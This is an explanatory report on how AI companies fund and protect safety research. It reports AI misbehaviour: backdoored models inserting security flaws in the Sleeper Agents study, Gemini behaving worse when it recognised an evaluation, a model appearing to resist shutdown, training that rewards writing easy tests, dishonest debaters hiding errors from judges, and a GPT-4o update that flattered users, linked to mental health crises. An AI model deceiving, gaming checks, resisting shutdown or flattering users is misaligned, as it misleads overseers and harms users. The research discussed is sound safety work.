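Anthropic's alignment researchers also studied a subject with little immediate use. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a meeting in July 2023 at which Evan Hubinger proposed building a deceptive version of Claude. Its public goal would be something like giving helpful answers, and its private goal would be to say "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether RLHF would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who led the meeting, warned that it might, because simple deception could be too inefficient to survive training. Hubinger answered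 that a negative result would be hard to interpret, since the researchers might not have tried hard enough to produce deception.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including RLHF, did not reliably stop the models from inserting flaws. The experiment showed that a company might fail to remove deception if it arose, but not that ordinary training produces deceptive models, because the researchers had trained the deception in deliberately.

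Delaney and colleagues found only one paper of this kind among the 80 they examined. They did not expect companies' incentives to do such work to grow much, and thought it might progress slowly without outside funding. Anthropic pursued it anyway, which product relevance alone does not easily explain.

The team's remit is now broader, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page covers both the risks of future models and the "ideal persona" for the current Claude. In October 2026 the team published a report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Such work can be useful for both current and future models, since small failures today may be early forms of serious ones. This overlap makes the team's size a poor guide to how much long-horizon research it does.

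### Why the research survived

Usefulness can explain why Anthropic supported interpretability after 2025, but not before. Ample revenue also came too late to explain the early support, since Anthropic released Claude to the general public only in July 2023, well after the research on superposition. Investors' money could have paid for the early work. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that the company had raised $7 billion and had about 300 employees by December 2023. But funding alone doesn't explain the support, because OpenAI also had plenty of money in 2023 and still turned down the Superalignment team's requests for compute.

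Recruitment is a better explanation for those years because its benefits are immediate. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported that Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced his move to Anthropic within the month. Anthropic gained an experienced research leader from its main competitor. Competition helped long-horizon research in this case because safety researchers could move to a rival employer. But the research could attract such people only because Anthropic already supported it.

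Anthropic's researchers had several powerful sponsors among the founders, who ran the company. Olah had led interpretability research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and Kaplan took part in the alignment team's technical discussions. The founders told Vox that they had left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on one powerful sponsor, who lost his influence after four and a half months.

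The founders' sponsorship best fits the timing of the interpretability research, although they also chose subjects that could be studied on existing models and produced striking results. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, a large competitor with similar products, moved away from sparse autoencoders in 2025, so they did not find the same method indispensable. Since Anthropic's first release audits, both sponsorship and usefulness for releases have supported the research. Their effects could be distinguished again only if Anthropic decided to continue an expensive line of interpretability research that had stopped helping with releases.

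### Staff, money and compute

The public figures describe the company much better than they describe its safety research:

| Measure | Reported figure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 5,300 in the whole company in September 2026 | How many work on interpretability and alignment |
| Money | $141.1 billion raised, and $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 | How much Anthropic spends on safety research |
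| Compute | 6% of research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026 | How much of that went to long-horizon work, and how the share has changed |

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, takes its staff and cash figures from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for its initial public offering. Cash clearly does not limit Anthropic's research, but its staff grew almost eighteenfold in less than three years. A hypothetical team of 15 people in December 2023, or 5 per cent of the staff, would now need about 265 people to keep the same share. Even if the team had tripled in size, it would now be a much smaller part of the company.

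Compute is the more useful measure, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety received about 6 per cent of the compute used for AI research in the sample week, and 12 per cent of the compute used for research carried out by AI. Anthropic called these figures conservative because work that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability work.

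Anthropic's 6 per cent and the 1 to 2 per cent that the New Yorker's sources gave for Superalignment have different denominators. Superalignment's figure was a share of all OpenAI's compute, including what it used to serve customers, while Anthropic's is a share of research compute. If research used a third of Anthropic's compute, 6 per cent of research compute would be 2 per cent of the total. Anthropic's figure also covers all its safety work, whereas Superalignment was one team. It covers only a single week, so it cannot show a trend. Anthropic spent more on compute in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Because its rate of spending more than doubled, the share going to safety research could have halved without any reduction in the compute it received.

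There is one documented case of Anthropic postponing a long-term safety project for a nearer-term one. In May 2026 it moved the target date for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic said it wanted to use the resources for a goal called "Leveling up across the board", which it expected to bring greater safety benefits. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, also published by Anthropic, records that the company finished building an automated system for finding ways past Claude's biological-weapons safeguards almost three months early.

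The claim about competition predicts this pattern, though the moonshots concern security, such as running systems on isolated networks, rather than alignment. Anthropic's explanation also points to a cause other than competition. The company thought powerful AI might arrive within one or two years and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible by then. If powerful AI does arrive that soon, research that takes five years may finish too late to help, and even a charity with no competitors would favour shorter projects.

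### What Anthropic told investors

Reuters reviewed a draft of the prospectus in September. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns on it were unclear. The company had to divide limited funds among compute, expensive researchers and safety, and the draft omitted the amount spent on safety. Anthropic nevertheless told investors it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI.

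Anthropic also listed among its advantages a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Interpretability now fits that description fairly well. The phrase is less reassuring for research that would never improve Claude, or that would give Anthropic a reason not to sell it. Mowshowitz thinks the published prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But prospectuses are poor evidence of motives, because lawyers write them partly to protect companies from lawsuits, which encourages long lists of risks and cautious promises.

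Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders will jointly direct a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, so Olah has as much say as the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Investors who wanted to cut interpretability research to raise profits couldn't outvote the founders.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, and that Anthropic warned investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The trust's power has grown since December 2023, when it chose one director out of five. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and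 employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees are better suited to a good governance body than to an AI safety body.

That distinction will matter more when the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover harder. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. These rules determine who makes decisions but don't reserve staff or compute for any line of research. A future board could honour Anthropic's public-benefit purpose and still decide that interpretability was no longer the best way to serve it.

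The voting rules also don't stop Anthropic's customers from leaving for a rival. In the draft, Anthropic said that new models drive its usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Careful study of a model's internals takes time, so this pressure could weaken release audits even if the research team kept all its staff.

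### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

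Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included this change in a list of Anthropic's recent failings. He also criticised a separate compliance framework that Anthropic had created to supplement the policy, because it contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei replied publicly that both changes were necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that its example has far more influence if its models are among the best. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

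On that view, a company that stops alone gives up its influence to less careful rivals and makes nobody safer. This argument is serious, and the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues gives it some support, since one team's caution does not slow the others. But it applies in almost any race. A company can lack a significant lead for years, and the pressure to continue is greatest when several companies are close together, which is also when a binding promise would have the most effect.

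Amodei pointed to costly decisions that Anthropic made without a pause pledge requiring them. It delayed its Mythos model, imposed strong biological safeguards, refused to sell to companies based in China and supported a California law on AI safety. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions had substantial costs, though he thinks other considerations compelled several of them. The decisions are good evidence that Anthropic still restrains itself, but outsiders can't hold it to making similar ones again, as they could have held it to the old pledge.

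The new policy relies more on public reporting, including Risk Reports on the danger from Anthropic's models. METR (2026) found that the first report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later found that it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback, and raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The correction supports the case for reporting, but it also shows that Anthropic's staff had missed a gap in the company's safeguards when the original assessment was published.

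Anthropic continued its interpretability research but dropped its pause pledge, although both had the same founders to defend them in the same market. The clearest difference is that the research had not required Anthropic to hold back a model, while the pledge would have done so when waiting was most expensive. Under the new rule, the company's lead over its rivals affects whether it will pause.

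Long-horizon alignment research and product-relevant safety work may not stay separate. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis quotes Hubinger, who now leads a team at Anthropic, as saying the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If Anthropic's researchers find signs of a dangerous hidden goal in a model that is ready for sale, they will have produced the kind of result the programme has promised since 2021. They could have argued under the earlier policy that Anthropic was obliged to pause until it had adequate safeguards, but under the current policy they would have to persuade the founders that stopping was worth losing ground to competitors.

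## Google DeepMind's AGI safety research

Anthropic's founders could protect its interpretability research because they controlled the company, but DeepMind's founders gave up control of theirs in 2014, when Google bought it for £400 million. The laboratory's AGI Safety and Alignment Team studies technical ways to prevent AI systems from causing a catastrophe that humanity might not survive. The team has outlasted a merger, a long effort to catch up with ChatGPT and a change of chief executive, but it now works much more closely with Google's product teams.

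### Origins and growth

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build AGI, and its researchers studied safety well before it sold a chatbot. They helped develop RLHF in 2017. *What is DeepMind's safety team working on?*, an explainer about the laboratory's earlier research, describes one team for near-term risks and another for risks from AGI. The second team studied goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but causes unwanted behaviour in new situations. Geoffrey Irving worked on debate there.

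DeepMind's early staff did not expect to make money from their research, according to Sifted. The company had nevertheless reported profits since 2020, partly by selling services to other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so those profits depended partly on what Alphabet was willing to pay. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, and the combined laboratory built the Gemini models. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer as saying that people who had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products for Google.

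The safety team grew quickly during this change. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that it grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent by August 2024. A reply in the comments on that post put the team at between 30 and 50 people, depending on whom one counted. If so, it had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. Research and engineering staff across Google DeepMind grew by about 27 per cent a year from 2022, according to the data firm Zeki, so the safety team probably grew faster than the laboratory as a whole.

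Legg was the team's executive sponsor. Anca Dragan, one of its leaders, also ran the wider safety organisation, which included the people who trained current Gemini models to behave safely. Google DeepMind had put long-horizon and product safety under one manager about two years before OpenAI did something similar. The team's next summary, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), lists open positions but gives no headcount, so the team's growth since 2024 is unknown.

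### How debate is supposed to work

The team uses the term "amplified oversight" for what others call scalable oversight. It wants people to judge an AI system's answer as well as they would if they understood every reason behind it. In a debate, one system defends an answer and another attacks it. The defender breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the attacker picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed claim until the disagreement is simple enough for a judge to settle.

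The judge can then check a large argument by looking at very little of it. If an argument has three levels and each claim rests on ten others, the bottom level has 1,000 claims, but the judge examines only one. This is enough if the attacker always finds the false claim. In theory, two perfect debaters allow a judge with limited time to decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

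Real AI systems are not perfect debaters. A dishonest debater can break an easy problem into many hard ones and hide an error among them, a tactic called an obfuscated argument. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the error. If exactly one of 100 equally obscure claims is false, a random challenge would find it 1 per cent of the time.

The team has tried to remove this advantage by changing the rules of debate. Shah and colleagues describe doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest system with limited computing power can prove its case even against a dishonest one with no such limit. But the honest system's work is manageable only relative to the length of an argument that a person could judge. The team wanted a method in which the work depended on the length of the argument in a form that an AI could judge.

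A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, makes progress on this problem. Instead of having to find the error, the attacker gives a probability for every claim, and the defender must say which probability is unreasonable. If all 100 claims must be true and the attacker gives each a 97 per cent chance, the whole argument has only about a 5 per cent chance of holding, assuming the errors are independent. A dishonest defender cannot easily show which estimate is too low, because it cannot locate the error either.

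### What happened when models debated

The team also tested debate on existing language models, without training them for it. In some tasks, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Theory suggested that a debate should help the judge almost as much as seeing the information directly, or even more, but it helped significantly less. In other tasks, the debaters and the judge had the same information, but the debaters were stronger models. Weak judges that read the debates did no better than weak judges that answered alone.

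The researchers found only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate. This result matters most for future systems, because debate is useful only if the judge benefits as the debaters improve. Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were quite good and blamed the models' poor judging. They planned to train models to judge more like people, then train the debaters and test whether the gaps closed.

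Nobody outside Google can yet tell whether that plan worked. Shah and Farquhar write that the amplified oversight researchers spend most of their effort on debate experiments but have not published them. Google DeepMind has clearly kept researchers working on debate for years, though it has no obvious product use. Debate remains unproven as a way to supervise superhuman systems, and the published experiments are mostly discouraging.

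Another of the team's methods, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), doesn't require the supervisor to detect every trick. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a coding system might learn to write easy tests that its later code will pass. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward and on the supervisor's approval, which can take expected benefits into account. The system gains nothing by preparing a trick for later, but it can still learn long plans if the supervisor understands why they are good. If the supervisor can't see the value of a good plan, the system loses the incentive to follow it, which is a form of alignment tax.

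### Why the team moved away from sparse autoencoders

In 2024 the team's interpretability researchers focused on sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's activations into recognisable features. They designed two improved versions and released Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders for Google's open Gemma models. They then asked whether the features had uses beyond describing a model.

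Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The baseline was a linear probe on the model's activations *x*:

P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ turns the total into a probability. A probe based on a sparse autoencoder takes feature strengths as input instead of *x*. The linear probes did better and took little compute to run, although it was plausible that the sparse autoencoder probe would do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a feature for harmful intent might not depend on incidental details of wording. Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

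Other experiments supported their decision. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the method on tasks such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. It looked promising at first, but simpler methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers wanted sparse autoencoders to win, but repeatedly saw the advantage disappear once they found a strong baseline.

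Sparse autoencoders may still be useful despite these results. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that the method may be weak at acting on concepts researchers already know but strong at discovering ones they don't. A test for harmful intent supplies the concept in advance, so it would miss that strength, which is a good reason not to treat the probe experiments as decisive.

However, autoencoders help with discovery only if the features they find are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data whose true features the experimenters knew. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for slightly less of the variation in that model's activations. Real activations may differ from the artificial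 data, but accounting for most of the variation does not establish that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

### The pragmatic strategy and its critics

By the end of 2025 the interpretability team had generalised from this experience. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends working directly on problems that matter for making AGI safe, choosing those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which can be tested now and stand in for problems researchers expect later. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its chain of thought, and inventing new ones only when these fail.

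Neel Nanda, who leads the team, took one of his examples in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) from a competitor, Anthropic, which had studied whether Claude Sonnet behaved differently when it recognised a test. Simple steering, which changes a model's activations along a chosen direction, had worked better than more complex methods. Nanda also told Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead, because he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

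A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before working it out. Nelson made much the same point about basic research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that researchers following the pragmatic strategy continue work because it beats simple baselines, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

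*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still allows exploratory projects if researchers limit the time they spend and then test what they learn on a proxy task. The proxy task does not have to be a product feature. For example, finding out why a model appeared to resist being shut down may help with future systems even if no customer asks for it. But a time limit will exclude some ideas that need years of work before anyone can test them. The harmful-intent task that helped decide the matter was also very close to a product need.

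The scientific reasons for the change are enough to explain it without commercial pressure. Any careful researcher would reconsider a method that took more resources and repeatedly performed worse than a simpler one. The team's next work favoured near-term problems more clearly. It worked on probes and helped to add them to Gemini's defences against misuse, where they had to fit into many parts of Google's systems. It also continued to support outside research on sparse autoencoders with a second version of Gemma Scope.

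### A plan for AGI, and more work on Gemini

In 2024, Shah and colleagues concluded that their main projects did not form a systematic way of reducing risk. Even perfect oversight during training might fail if the system behaved differently in new situations. They began mapping the ways alignment could fail so that they could set priorities. This work led to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which the laboratory published in April 2025.

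In the post announcing the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) treats monitoring as a safeguard alongside training. A monitor checks an AI system's actions before it takes them. The monitor must detect when it cannot tell whether an action is safe, and should then reject the action or request further review. Interpretability and MONA support the plan by making the system's decisions easier to understand. Legg leads an AGI Safety Council at the laboratory, which gives this work a senior supporter outside the team.

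Shah and Farquhar still recommended the paper in July 2026 as the best account of the team's overall vision, but they also wrote that the team was now "fully in the midgame" and focused more on putting its work into production. The change affected most of its research:

| Area | Position in 2024 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Mainly sparse autoencoders | Probes, investigations of suspicious behaviour and tools for comparing models |
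| Amplified oversight | Theory of debate and tests on untrained debaters | More theory, and mostly unpublished experiments on debate |
| Aligning current models | Left mainly to the Gemini Safety group | Joint projects with Gemini teams |
| Monitoring | Part of the plan for future work | Monitors for agents that Google uses internally, and research on chains of thought |
| Assessing severe risks | A new framework led by a small team | A much larger effort spread across Google |

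The clearest change is the team's joint projects with Gemini, which it calls Deep Alignment. The team used to prefer conceptual work that might apply to superintelligence. It avoided Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future dangers. It now studies how Gemini's training affects the model's safety and tries to get improvements into the product.

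Shah and Farquhar give reasons for this that do not depend on competition. Today's models may resemble the systems that will soon speed up AI research, so solutions that work on them could transfer. Choices made now may also shape later models. And if near-future versions of Gemini drive AI research, researchers will need to align those versions and won't have time to wait for a better theory. These reasons are sensible, but they make product work hard to distinguish from long-horizon work. A project could still be called AGI safety even if its value to Gemini had become the main reason for funding it.

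The research on chains of thought more plausibly serves both purposes. The team argues that when a task is too hard for a model to complete without writing down its reasoning, the text must contain information that a monitor can use. The team tested this on language models and developed a measure called opaque serial depth, which estimates how much consecutive computation a design can perform without visible intermediate steps. The measure would help assess designs like Astra's before they became common, and the team has already applied it to a Gemma model that generates text by a different method.

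### Publishing less

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan reports that DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI so that competitors could not immediately benefit. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that the laboratory had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's and OpenAI's models.

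DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. A six-month delay would matter more for a flaw in a model already on sale than for a theory of debate that might be useful in ten years. Rules against publishing embarrassing results especially affect safety researchers, because finding weaknesses is part of their job.

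The team still publishes such findings. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised an evaluation, because it interpreted the exercise as a test of strategy. The team also advised more than 70 outside projects in two years. Its recent debate experiments and most of its work on safeguards remain unpublished, but Shah and Farquhar don't attribute this to the publication rules. The debate experiments may be unfinished, and details of safeguards can help attackers. Still, a team can grow and work on long-term problems while contributing less to public knowledge. Rivals would then benefit less from work like Project B, and those benefits were what made it worth more to society than to the firm.

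### What has kept the team going

Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists do speculative research with less worry about revenue. But that money has not protected all such research. Nolan reports that DeepMind reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures and won its developers a Nobel Prize. Some moved to Gemini projects and others to different areas of science. Hassabis told Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that laboratories must also balance serving customers with training models. The safety team does not disclose how much compute it receives in either of its summaries.

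Usefulness to products explains the team's direction since 2024 better than its survival before then. Debate and sparse autoencoders were of little use to Gemini when the team was growing by more than a third a year. However, the growth figures include people who tested Gemini for dangerous capabilities, so they may account for some of the increase. Their work also helps explain why risk assessment expanded across Google. The first version of the framework that governs it contained no firm commitments, which may have made it easier for a large company to adopt.

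The founders' interest in AGI safety is the explanation for this research that fits the longest period. Legg sponsored the team in 2024, and Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reports that he still leads the technical AGI safety teams. Hassabis has moved further from daily management. In August 2026 he gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations and reported directly to Google's chief executive. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that engineers said the laboratory was losing independence. Google disputed that and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis said in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would continue to advise the laboratory's leaders.

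In the reorganisation that followed, Google planned to move a different group, a responsibility team of about 90 people, out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation in September, according to *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026). Some staff feared that being closer to lobbyists would make the team less independent. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes the team's members as specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Their work was much closer to current products than debate is, so product relevance did not guarantee that a team would stay in DeepMind.

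Several members of the AGI safety team left in 2026 because they disagreed with what Google or AI companies in general were doing, not because they had lost resources, as far as their public statements show. Alex Turner resigned in June over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Raj reports in *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'* that Josh Engels enjoyed his work but left for METR because he thought companies were approaching self-improving AI too quickly. Bilal Chughtai gave similar reasons for his resignation, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026).

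Legg's support is therefore the best explanation for the team's continuity, though the evidence that a sponsor mattered is weaker than for Superalignment, whose compute problems reportedly worsened after it lost its sponsor. Legg is still in his post, so nobody has seen the AGI safety team compete for resources without him. If he left, the team's debate research would best show how much his support had mattered, because it has no reported use in Gemini that could also justify its resources.

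## Safety work on current products that was also cut or neglected

Google planned to move a product-focused responsibility team out of DeepMind in 2026. Microsoft and Meta had broken up teams with similar jobs three years earlier. If competition protects product-relevant safety work, as the claim requires, these teams should have been fairly secure.

### Two teams closed in 2023

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. A separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the principles, but designers often didn't know what to do with them, a former employee said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The ethics and society team peaked in 2020 at about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. It invented a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do, and later studied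 the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

In October 2022 Microsoft cut its ethics and society team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained in a recorded meeting that pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he answered that the pressures remained the same. He also said that the team was evolving, with more of its work moving into product groups, and would not disappear. Microsoft closed the team on 6 March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

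The Microsoft manager responsible for the cut said at the time that he made it because of the hurry to release products. Few cuts to safety teams have such direct evidence of a commercial cause. Saving money is a weaker explanation. Even if each of the last seven employees cost $500,000 a year, Microsoft saved only $3.5 million a year. It had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

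In 2022 the team warned that Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's image model, could imitate an artist's style so closely that the results were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The team proposed blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace for the work of artists whose names users searched for. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in its test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

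The warning described a risk to Microsoft's brand, but the people most exposed were artists, who had no reason to be customers of an image generator that copied their work. Members of the team said they usually tried to support product development. They had no reported power to stop a launch, but they could slow one down by asking for changes. Both facts help explain why Microsoft could easily give up a team concerned with an imminent product.

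Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and said that its overall investment in such work was growing. Two months after the closure, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reported that the company would hire more people for the programme. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, oversaw the council in charge together with Scott, one of the two executives whose demands for speed Montgomery had cited.

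Microsoft's responsible AI function has since become more formal. In the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, executives promised "more flexible and agile" ways of managing risk. By 2026 the company had rewritten its internal standard after consulting more than 80 employees from over 30 teams. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also records that nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers received training, and that the company consulted more than 250 clinicians before releasing Copilot Health, a tool for exploring health questions.

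These activities help Microsoft comply with laws and reassure cautious customers. The consultation on Copilot Health also shows that some scrutiny happens before release. But the closed team's job was to challenge designs while there was still time to change them, and training figures don't measure how often anyone at Microsoft now succeeds in doing that.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most members were joining Meta's generative AI product group, while others were moving to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the former members would continue to support this work across the company. Like Microsoft, Meta lost its central team as the expertise moved into product groups.

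Meta later loosened some of its product rules. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta allowed its chatbots to engage in explicit romantic role-play after families had sued Character.AI, another chatbot company, over teenagers who formed romantic attachments to its bots. It is unclear whether the old team would have prevented this, but the decision shows that companies do not reliably add safeguards when a current product is known to harm users.

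### How an update taught ChatGPT to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model much more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI had not closed a team or lost interest in its current product. Its staff had tested the update extensively, and some of them had noticed that something was wrong.

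OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. For this one, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to the chatbot's memory may also have contributed.

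OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but a hypothetical example shows how a modest change can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a balanced answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. Raising feedback from a fifth of the total reward to two-fifths lowers the balanced answer's score from 7.4 to 6.8 and raises the flattering answer's from 6.6 to 7.2. The flattering answer scores higher once feedback makes up more than a third of the reward, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards flattery in similar conversations.

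OpenAI next tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on small groups of users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Four employees described these results to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff.

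The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers had doubts, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. By both accounts, OpenAI's managers gave more weight to the favourable results from users and released the update.

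OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although the company said in its published guidelines that the model should avoid it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI also could not expect more capable models to solve the problem, since Ren and colleagues had found that such models tended to do worse on a sycophancy benchmark.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. These complaints exposed the fault, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

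### Harms that satisfied users did not report

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that Altman had also called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the flattery that OpenAI's most vocal users found ridiculous, but less obvious flattery remained in the default model until August.

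In March, Altman and other executives began receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Other users became convinced that they could talk to spirits or had made a dangerous mathematical discovery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis that would not have happened otherwise, but they are much more serious than bad business advice.

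OpenAI was slow to see how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania because its investigators were searching conversations for other problems, such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Tests on small groups of users could not have revealed the scale either. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed such signs, about 560,000 people at the time. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. Even if all seven came to harm, their answers would barely change the average rating, and someone losing touch with reality might rate the chatbot positively.

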